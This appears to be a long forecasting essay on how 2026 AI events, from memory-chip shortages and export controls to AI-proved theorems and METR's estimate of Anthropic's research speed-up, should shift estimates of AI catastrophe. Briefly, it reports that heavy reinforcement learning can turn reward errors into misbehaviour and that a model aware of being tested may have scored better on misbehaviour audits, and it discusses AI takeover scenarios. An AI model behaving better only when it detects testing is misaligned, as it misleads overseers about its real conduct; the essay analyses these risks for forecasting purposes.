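Phone and computer makers cannot get enough memory chips. The market research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). In August, IDC had forecast a larger drop of 16.7% for 2026, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

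AI demand is causing the memory shortage. Faisal (2026) reports in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* that long-term supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of all memory capacity, and that IDC expects no relief until late 2028. AI companies are outbidding phone makers, so most of the shortage falls on phones. But it also raises the price of AI hardware, and Wang (2026) reports in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* that memory prices will probably keep climbing through 2027. If higher memory prices slowed the growth of AI compute by a fifth for two years, Whitfill and colleagues' rule would imply a delay of about five months in AI progress, which is probably an overestimate.

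The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. The controls hold back Chinese developers, but American companies build the most capable models, so the controls hardly affect when anyone first reaches a milestone. Milestones might even come slightly sooner, since American buyers can get the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China.

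On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts already public technology and access through websites and apps. The controls could slow the spread of Chinese AI to other countries. They would take no chips away from the leading American developers and would probably cause almost no delay to frontier AI.

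**Votes against data centres.** On 3 November American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A company that loses a site can usually build elsewhere, with a delay of some months and a worse power connection. The measures are also small compared with the worldwide expansion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The delay would be more serious if the votes led to statewide bans.

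Together these events might justify raising the probability of tight resources from 30% to 40%. Even that may be too much, because resources count as "tight" only if they stay tight long enough to matter by 2040, and the memory shortage should end a decade before then. In the model, this change lowers the chance of early arrival from 44% to 42% and the catastrophe estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With the larger direct effect, the catastrophe estimate falls by about a quarter of a point.

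### Does delay buy safety?

These small changes depend on the assumption that extra time is mildly useful. Some people think extra time to prepare is much more valuable. Others worry about a hardware overhang, in which chips pile up during the delay and progress afterwards may be faster than it would have been.

The equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* can show when each argument applies. The table below starts from AI that can replace a company's programmers and assumes that safety research always gets the same share of compute. (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which has a very similar model, sets that share at 5%.)

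| What happens | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Months spent on capability research | Total compute for safety research by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows research | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Half as much compute throughout | 22 | 22 | 85% |
| Compute stops growing for the first year | 25 | 25 | 71% |
| Capability research stops for the first year, but compute keeps growing | 23 | 11 | 195% |

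The last row shows a hardware overhang. A year without research delays the result by only five months, because the developer returns to four times as much compute and works twice as fast. Society then has 11 months of progress to observe and react to, instead of 18.

A chip shortage prevents a stock of unused hardware from building up and slows the growth of computing power. The overhang argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that the memory shortage is harmless or mildly helpful. It applies more strongly to a ban on training that leaves chip factories running, or to an investment collapse that leaves finished data centres for sale at low prices. Even after a collapse, the overhang might be modest, since chipmakers with few orders will cut production and existing hardware will age.

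A chip shortage may help safety research less than people hope, because it reduces safety researchers' compute along with everyone else's. With half the compute throughout, they get four extra months but 15% less compute in total (last column). Whether this helps them depends on whether time or hardware limits their work. Legislators don't need chips, so the extra months are a clear gain for them if they use the time.

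A delay caused by a chip shortage may not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because nobody has planned how to use the time and slower progress makes the risk seem less urgent. Larsen and Dean think that even the year their cap might gain would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable system of controls. Anthropic recently had a plan for its own delay. 机器之心 reports that the company put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and turned to alignment research and protecting its models from theft. Six weeks used this way could reduce risk more than six months of waiting for memory chips.

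A forecaster can put either argument into the model by changing H's risk for late arrival. If time is very valuable, that risk might be 10%, and news of tight resources lowers the estimate by 1.6 points. If delay does more harm than good, the risk might be 30%, and the same news raises the estimate from 14.3% to 14.8%. Few people can be sure which argument is right, and that is a reason to keep the change small.

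### Rivals and efficiency

Unlike earthquakes, chip controls target particular countries. By holding China back, American controls may extend the leading companies' lead, giving them more time to stop and test a worrying model. That would lower the chance of catastrophe under H whatever the date. The strongest objection is that controls also worsen rivalry, by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust American proposals for joint limits, and that the leading companies are also racing each other.

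This argument matters more to the estimate than the delay does. If controls lowered both of H's risks by one percentage point, from 25% and 20% to 24% and 19%, the overall estimate would fall by half a point, nearly as much as it would change if we learned for certain that resources will be tight. If controls raised both risks by one point, the estimate would rise by half a point. People who disagree about chip controls should therefore spend less time on how many months the controls delay China and more on whether they make an agreement more likely.

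The controls also work less well if frontier AI needs fewer chips than people thought. After Kaplan's post, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure of 10²⁶ operations really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said this only of "most" of the year's models, so the strongest could have used more, and that the compute needed for dangerous abilities matters most. Both points seem right, so the disclosure weakens the case for compute limits but doesn't show that they are useless. It is also a problem for existing law, because California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold in their rules for frontier AI, according to 机器之心.

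A chip shortage may push developers to get more out of the chips they have, and there is a lot to gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Developers can improve their data without buying the newest chips, so a shortage might speed up that work and offset part of the delay it causes.

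But AI companies already have a strong incentive to be efficient, because whatever compute they save goes into a better model. Some methods also help much more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times more efficient, but gives a 4 times improvement when the run is 100,000 times larger. A company short of chips would gain little from it. But Davidson suspects that this scale dependence has only a small effect on overall progress, given how companies probably measure their gains.

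Scarcity could also affect how dangerous AI is by changing which models companies build. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. A memory shortage might do the same, since larger models need more memory to run. Models can improve a lot this way. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. But this approach may be less safe, because heavy reinforcement learning can turn any mistake in the reward into bad behaviour.

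Anthropic's audits give this worry some support. Four recent Claude models went through the same later training, and those with larger base models misbehaved less. Their misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its score, and four models from one company can't establish a general rule. For now, this is a reason to raise H's risks by at most a fraction of a point during a long shortage.

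### When investment collapses

A fall in AI investment is harder to classify than an earthquake or a ballot measure, because investors' decisions depend partly on what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters saw high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to bring in far more revenue. Given that split, people will disagree about the reason if investment falls.

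To see how much the reason matters, suppose that under each worldview there is a 15% chance that AI investment collapses because of some outside event, such as a financial crisis. The chance of a collapse because AI disappoints is another 5% under H and another 25% under L. Suppose also that any collapse leaves resources tight.

| What the forecaster knows about the cause | Probability of H | Early arrival | Catastrophe by 2100 |
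|---|---|---|---|
| A financial crisis caused it | 50% | 30% | 12.3% |
| AI's disappointing results caused it | 17% | 17% | 5.5% |
| Nothing | 33% | 23% | 8.9% |

The estimates range from 5.5% to 12.3%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the cause would be wrong to leave the probabilities of the worldviews at 50%. That would be as big a mistake as estimating the risk from the correlation after an earthquake.

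There are two reasons to expect a smaller fall than the middle row shows. First, investors care about profit, and very capable AI could still lose them money, for example if competition drives prices down to cost. The chance of disappointed investors given H should therefore be higher than 5%. Second, disappointing results are mainly evidence about whether scaling works, and only weak evidence about whether AI is easy to direct. For the forecaster who thinks control has a 75% chance of being hard if scaling works easily and a 25% chance if it doesn't, the same disappointment lowers the estimate from 12.6% to 8.5%.

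### Telling an outside shock from a disappointment

The most useful test of whether an event is an outside shock is whether it would have happened anyway, on about the same scale, if the latest AI models had turned out much better or much worse. An earthquake is clearly an outside shock, and so is a rise in interest rates that hits house builders as hard as AI companies. A fall in investment is not an outside shock if it starts the week after a costly new model barely beats the old one.

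Few of the events of 2026 fully pass this test. The memory chip shortage and the votes against data centres are signs of AI's success, which H made more probable. If AI were useless, nobody would be buying up the world's memory chips, and there would be far fewer data centres to vote against. But someone who has followed the models themselves has already taken that success into account. For them, a rise in phone prices adds almost no evidence, just as the barometer adds none for someone who has measured the air pressure. Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents mostly cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. None of these is evidence about how controllable AI is.

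When the cause of a slowdown in AI progress is disputed, how AI companies use their remaining chips can help identify it. If they keep putting them into larger models and more experiments, they still think the methods work and are short of chips. If they have chips to spare and stop scaling up, the results probably disappointed them. Another useful measure is whether AI kept improving per unit of compute. A shortage reduces the amount of compute but shouldn't make each unit less productive, except by ruling out methods that work only at large scale.

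A delay can also raise a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic postponed its pretraining run over concerns about AI that improves itself. If a company slows down because its models are advancing faster than it can supervise them, the delay is a sign of H, and the estimate should probably go up even though AI will arrive a little later.

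When the cause is uncertain, the forecaster can make an estimate for each explanation and weight it by that explanation's probability. In the investment example, a collapse of unknown origin is equally likely to come from a crisis or from disappointing AI, so the estimate is 50% × 12.3% + 50% × 5.5%, which gives the 8.9% in the table. If the forecaster then learns that a bank failure came before the collapse and that the newest models had met expectations, most of the weight moves to the crisis and the estimate rises back towards 12.3%.

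## Unexpectedly general abilities from scaled models

When weak results drive investors away, the catastrophe estimate falls because weak results were improbable under H. Surprisingly strong results raise it. Suppose a company trains a larger model by its usual methods, the model gains useful skills that nobody trained it for, and this outcome was three times as probable under H as under L.

The odds of H go from 1:1 to 3:1, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. Chips, money and energy are no more plentiful than before, so the figures under each worldview stay the same. Under H there is a 71% chance of early arrival and a 23.55% chance of catastrophe, and under L the chances are 17% and 2.17%. The new estimates are:

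Early arrival: 75% × 71% + 25% × 17% = 57.5%

Catastrophe: 75% × 23.55% + 25% × 2.17% = 18.2%

The chance of early arrival rises by 13.5 points, about as much as it fell when a war made resources tight. But the catastrophe estimate rises by 5.3 points, about nine times the 0.6-point drop caused by the war.

### Where the forecaster starts

When evidence bears only on the worldview, the change in the catastrophe estimate equals the change in the probability of H times the gap between the two worldviews' risks, which is 21.4 points in this model. Even among people who agree that the likelihood ratio is 3, the change in the probability of H depends on the probability they started with.

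| H before | H after | Catastrophe before | Catastrophe after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 3.2% | 5.1% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 75% | 12.9% | 18.2% | +5.3 |
| 95% | 98% | 22.5% | 23.2% | +0.7 |

(The last column comes from the unrounded figures.)

The person at 95% already expected results like this. The person at 5% still thinks L is much more likely, although their catastrophe estimate has grown by more than half. The catastrophe estimate changes most, by 5.7 points, for someone who starts at about 37%. So someone whose estimate changes little after a striking result isn't necessarily ignoring it. Three independent surprises of this size would move the person at 5% to 59%, but successive AI results are rarely independent.

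The 5.3-point increase also depends on a link between easy scaling and hard control, because skills a model wasn't trained for are mostly evidence about scaling. With only a partial link (hard control is 75% likely if scaling is easy and 25% likely if it isn't), the same surprise raises the forecaster's catastrophe estimate from 12.6% to 15.5%. With no link, the estimate rises from 12.3% to 12.7%, entirely because of the earlier date. The timeline estimate moves by 13.5 points in every case.

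### Getting the ratio from earlier predictions

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) is the standard example of a scaled model with unexpectedly general abilities. It had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer questions and write simple code. It could also add three-digit numbers with about 80% accuracy. Until then, developers had usually trained or adapted a separate system for each task.

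H surely made this more probable than L did, but it is hard to say how much more. Researchers had shown earlier that year that prediction errors fall smoothly as language models grow, but this did not reveal which skills would appear. Few people had written down a probability for what GPT-3 turned out to do, so anyone who now says that L gave it a 30% or 3% chance is choosing that number already knowing the result.

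The solution is to use forecasts that people made before the result. The probability that holders of one worldview gave the result, divided by the probability that holders of the other gave it, measures how strongly the result favours the first worldview. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives a well-documented example. The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for gifted school students, by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. An AI did win gold by then, so the ratio is about 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's view.

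Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by 2.3. Both factors are close to the ratio between the two men's forecasts, which suggests that he was neither overstating nor understating how much he would update.

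A forecaster who would update after a success must also update in the other direction after a failure. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Similarly, if a surprise this year has a 30% chance under H and a 10% chance under L, a surprise raises the probability of H from 50% to 75%. A year without one lowers it to 44% and lowers the catastrophe estimate to 11.5%. Anyone who raises their estimate after each breakthrough but doesn't lower it after each quiet year will end up too worried.

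Ratios taken from a single pair of forecasters are usually too large. One commenter on the bet thought observers should favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.05 rather than 2, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely conceded the point. The medal result tested a few hours of thought by each of them, and their deeper views only indirectly. Their deeper disagreement was also about how smoothly AI progresses, rather than between H and L, and Christiano thought a medal would reveal little about "deep facts about intelligence".

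### What won the olympiad

Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. How much this should have changed anyone's estimates depends on what they expected beforehand and on the kind of system that achieved it.

By then the medal was largely expected. In May 2025 the betting market Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 82%. An expected event can raise an estimate only so far, because by Bayes' rule the probability of H after an event cannot exceed its earlier probability divided by the probability of the event. For a forecaster at 50% who agreed with the market, that limit is 50% ÷ 82%, or 61%, which would put the catastrophe estimate at 15.2%. The forecaster would reach the limit only if H had made the medal certain. Most of the evidence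 had arrived earlier, in the results that pushed the price up, so a person who had already updated on those had little reason to update again on the medal.

The winning system was more of a surprise. One trader on Manifold thought OpenAI's o3 model was hopeless at olympiads and was counting on Google's AlphaProof. AlphaProof solves only mathematics problems and writes its proofs only in Lean, a language that a computer can check. With a separate program for geometry, it had solved four olympiad problems in 2024. Such a system is about as likely to succeed under L as under H, because L is compatible with engineers building an excellent tool for one job. The same medal might shift the odds by a factor of 2 if the winner is a general language model, which can also write letters and computer code, and hardly at all if it is AlphaProof.

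Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* made separate forecasts for AlphaProof and language models before the contest. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, mostly through laborious solutions that no person would want to read. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6, normally the hardest, or find a creative solution.

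The language models did solve problem 3, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was only incremental. Problem 3 was unusually easy that year, rated 25 on a scale where the one unsolved problem scored 50, and an earlier Google model had already solved a problem rated 30. This is a fair reading of the problems, but the earlier article had said that solving problem 3 or 6 would at the very least be a leap forward in writing proofs. A forecaster who explains away a 5% event afterwards, however sensibly, loses much of the protection that an advance prediction gives. The forecast should have specified the problem's difficulty rather than its number.

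The reliability of the models' proofs does bear on H. The models had a single attempt at each problem, and their five solutions contained no logical gaps. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so the developers had somehow made their models reliable at work that is hard to grade. If training can do that for mathematics, it may do it for other subjects too, which H implies and L makes doubtful.

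### The proofs of 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes much bigger results from May to November 2026. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and several independent checking programs have verified it.

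Some forecasts about the Millennium problems come close to H and L. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems. The median forecast was 20% by 2030. The highest quarter of forecasts were at least 50%, and the lowest quarter were 10% or less. Most experts with high forecasts thought modest improvements to current language models would be enough. Those with low forecasts often thought current models could never do it and AI would need entirely new designs. This is nearly the same disagreement about scaling that separates H from L.

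Dividing 50% by 10% gives a ratio of 5, but there are reasons to use a smaller one. The two groups are the extremes of the panel, so chance and different readings of the question will have exaggerated the gap between them. Some of the low forecasts also reflected the prize rules. Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, points out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. He gave only 2% for 2027 for that reason, but 40% for 2030. A ratio of about 3 seems defensible for the first Millennium problem, and with that ratio the worked example applies unchanged.

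The second Millennium problem should change estimates less than the first. After Navier–Stokes, anyone who holds L has to accept that language models can do mathematics of that kind, and only the timing of the next proof remains in question. According to Williams, superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve another one by the end of the year. But a result that seemed unlikely beforehand is not necessarily strong evidence for either worldview. Someone undecided between the two could reach 10% because H implies 15% and L implies 5%, a ratio of 3, or because H implies 11% and L implies 9%, a ratio of 1.2. If both imply 10%, the result favours neither.

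Two other facts slightly reduce the Riemann proof's weight as evidence. First, a person steered the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, though he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Second, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof months earlier, which he wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, one determined person could solve the problem, and the AI-assisted proof is weaker evidence of ability far beyond the human range.

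### What forecasters got wrong

If capability surprises favour H, and people who hold H are the ones who worry, then worried people should have predicted recent AI progress better than others. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part and finalised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

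By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table lists the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
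| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups, especially the superforecasters, expected much slower progress than occurred. If experts stood for H and superforecasters for L, the average ratio of 2.5 would raise H from 50% to 72%. Multiplying the four ratios would give 65 to 1, but the four results largely reflect the same surprise, faster progress in language models, which would then be counted four times.

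The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters partly because experts are generally optimistic about their own fields. Experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

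Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

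The most important finding here is that participants' short-run accuracy had a close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk the institute examined. People who thought AI very dangerous predicted the next three years about as well as people who dismissed the danger.

That removes one argument for raising the catastrophe estimate after capability surprises, which is that the worried have earned more trust by being right. But the scores combined AI questions with ones about hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so someone could have foreseen the olympiad medal and lost the advantage by misjudging carbon capture. Capability surprises should still raise the estimate if those particular results were more probable if H is true than if it is false, even if the worried aren't better forecasters in general.

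Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 is a narrower test because all its questions were about AI. Its 421 respondents were mostly junior people with short timelines, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better and cheaper than people at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts about benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) than those who expected them later. But the two groups scored about equally well on those questions, averaging −0.014 and +0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

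Benchmark scores are hard to use as evidence about worldviews because people can have long timelines for different reasons. Some may expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others, such as Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, expect fast progress but think benchmarks reveal little about real work. A high score doesn't surprise the second group, so for them the likelihood ratio is near 1. A routine benchmark record therefore probably deserves a ratio of 1.2 or 1.5 rather than 3. A ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of H from 50% to 60% and the catastrophe estimate from 12.9% to 15%.

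Other questions separate the worldviews better. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. They also differed over whether computing power is enough. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* put superforecasters' own figures for chip prices and spending into a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which then gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. Superforecasters accepted much of the growth in resources but doubted that resources would produce such a system, and unexpected skills in scaled-up models are evidence about whether they would.

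### From surprise to expectation

Benchmark results had mostly stopped surprising the respondents in Epoch AI's review. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and underestimated them on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual). None of these errors is a strong reason to change one's worldview.

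Their forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were much worse. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. This surprise bears directly on the risk of catastrophe, because a model that helps people make weapons is dangerous under L as well. If it added half a point to every risk in the model, the overall estimate would rise by half a point even with H still at 50%.

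Some groups of forecasters have corrected their underestimates of AI progress faster than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected much of their error, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

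A forecaster who repeatedly underestimates progress should raise the next forecast in advance instead of waiting to be surprised again. Forecasters can also overcorrect. When OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, the median forecast in Epoch AI's survey went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it. But if the correction is roughly the right size, the next strong result provides little new information about H.

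### Why a surprise might not raise the risk

Yudkowsky read the Riemann proof as a warning. He called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. A sign named in advance is better evidence than one found afterwards. But without probabilities we can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and Yudkowsky's remark doesn't establish how likely the proof was if dangerous AI is still far off.

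The result may count slightly against the old fears. In a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that has to tackle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude proved the hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance without doing anything like that. Anyone who thought that an AI able to prove it would probably seize resources on a vast scale should now consider that a little less likely.

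Uneven abilities are another reason for caution. Williams suggests that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Under H, *general* ability comes easily, and a model with such uneven abilities is poor evidence for that. Suppose the proof favours H over L by 3 to 1, but the chance that a model so good at mathematics would be mediocre at everyday work is only 30% under H and 60% under L. If the model turns out to be mediocre at everyday work, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the catastrophe estimate rises to 15% rather than 18.2%.

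Developers can most easily train models on tasks where success is clear, such as writing Lean proofs that pass the checker. Growing revenue is better evidence of broad ability than progress on these tasks, but it could come largely from programming, so forecasters would need to know what customers are buying.

The most serious objection is that the unexpected generality of scaled models may lower the estimate of catastrophe. A model that generalises better than expected from human writing might also generalise well from its instructions. If so, the evidence favours the mixed case, in which scaling and control are both easy.

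For example, the forecaster who thinks control is 75% likely to be hard if scaling is easy starts with an estimate of 12.6%. Suppose that when scaling isn't easy, the surprise is equally probable whether control is easy or hard. Suppose also that, compared with that baseline, the surprise is twice as probable if scaling is easy but control is hard, and six times as probable if both are easy.

| Scaling | Control | Probability before | Relative likelihood of the surprise | Probability after | Chance of catastrophe |
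|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 37.5% | 2 | 37.5% | 23.6% |
| Easy | Easy | 12.5% | 6 | 37.5% | 2.7% |
| Not easy | Hard | 12.5% | 1 | 6.25% | 20.9% |
| Not easy | Easy | 37.5% | 1 | 18.75% | 2.2% |

The probability that scaling works easily still rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability of early arrival still rises to 57.5%. But the catastrophe estimate falls to 11.6%, whereas it would have risen to 15.5% with equal likelihoods of 3 in the first two rows. Forecasters who fully agree on how a surprise changes the timeline can therefore disagree on whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

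The choice between those likelihoods depends partly on how the model acquired its skill. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text that was mostly human, so its unexpected breadth fits the hopeful reading fairly well. Models that do well at mathematics also rely on a great deal of reinforcement learning, which may teach habits that no human writer had, so their successes are weaker evidence that control is easy. Direct observations of these models' behavior could change the likelihoods a good deal. Until a forecaster has weighed those observations, a mathematical breakthrough justifies changing the timeline more than the catastrophe estimate.

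## Faster algorithms and AI that speeds up AI research

Much AI news concerns the overall rate of progress. Faster progress can come from more money and chips, from better methods, or from AI systems that help with the research. Money and chips are resource evidence, while AI that can do research was more probable under H. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much each cause contributed before updating.

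### Explaining away

Suppose AI companies spend heavily with 70% probability, whichever worldview is true, and that the chance of a year of fast progress is as follows:

| | Large spending | Small spending |
|---|---|---|
| H | 90% | 60% |
| L | 60% | 10% |

Someone who knows only that progress was fast averages over the two levels of spending. Fast progress then has a probability of 81% under H and 45% under L, a ratio of 1.8, which raises the probability of H from 50% to 64%. If they then learn that the companies spent a lot, the ratio becomes 90 to 60 and the probability of H falls to 60%. If they learn instead that the companies spent little, the ratio becomes 60 to 10 and the probability of H rises to 86%. With the outlook for resources unchanged, the catastrophe estimate is 15.0% in the first case and 20.5% in the second.

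This pattern is called *explaining away*. When a surprise has two possible causes, confirming one weakens the case for the other. A barometer needle can be low because the air pressure is low or because a finger is holding it down, so someone who sees the finger no longer has any special reason to expect a storm. Spending explains away only part of the fast year, because even with large spending, fast progress was more likely under H than under L.

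The result depends on how much money can achieve under L. Someone who thinks that larger budgets achieve little under L might lower the 60% in the table to 15%. The ratio is then 6 at either level of spending, so the size of the budget no longer matters. If the figure were below 15%, large spending would strengthen the case for H, because it would show that more money produces more ability.

### Better methods

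*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) offers a way to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger training runs. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the gap between them predicts the model's result. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared ability with training compute and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a given ability needs about a sixth as much training compute one year later.

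If training compute also grew fourfold a year, better methods and more compute together would be equivalent to a 24-fold increase in compute each year, and methods would account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan likewise credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. But "methods" here covers everything except training compute, including better data. Developers also need money and chips to run the experiments that find better methods.

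The estimate doesn't separate improvements found by people from those found by AI. Most of the models behind it date from before AI agents could do much research, so it mainly measures what people achieved. A steady rate of improvement is about as likely under L as under H, since skilled engineers can keep making a technology more efficient without its abilities becoming general. The estimate should therefore affect the timeline more than the probability of H.

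### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's results. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified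 tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. But AI working alone could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training.

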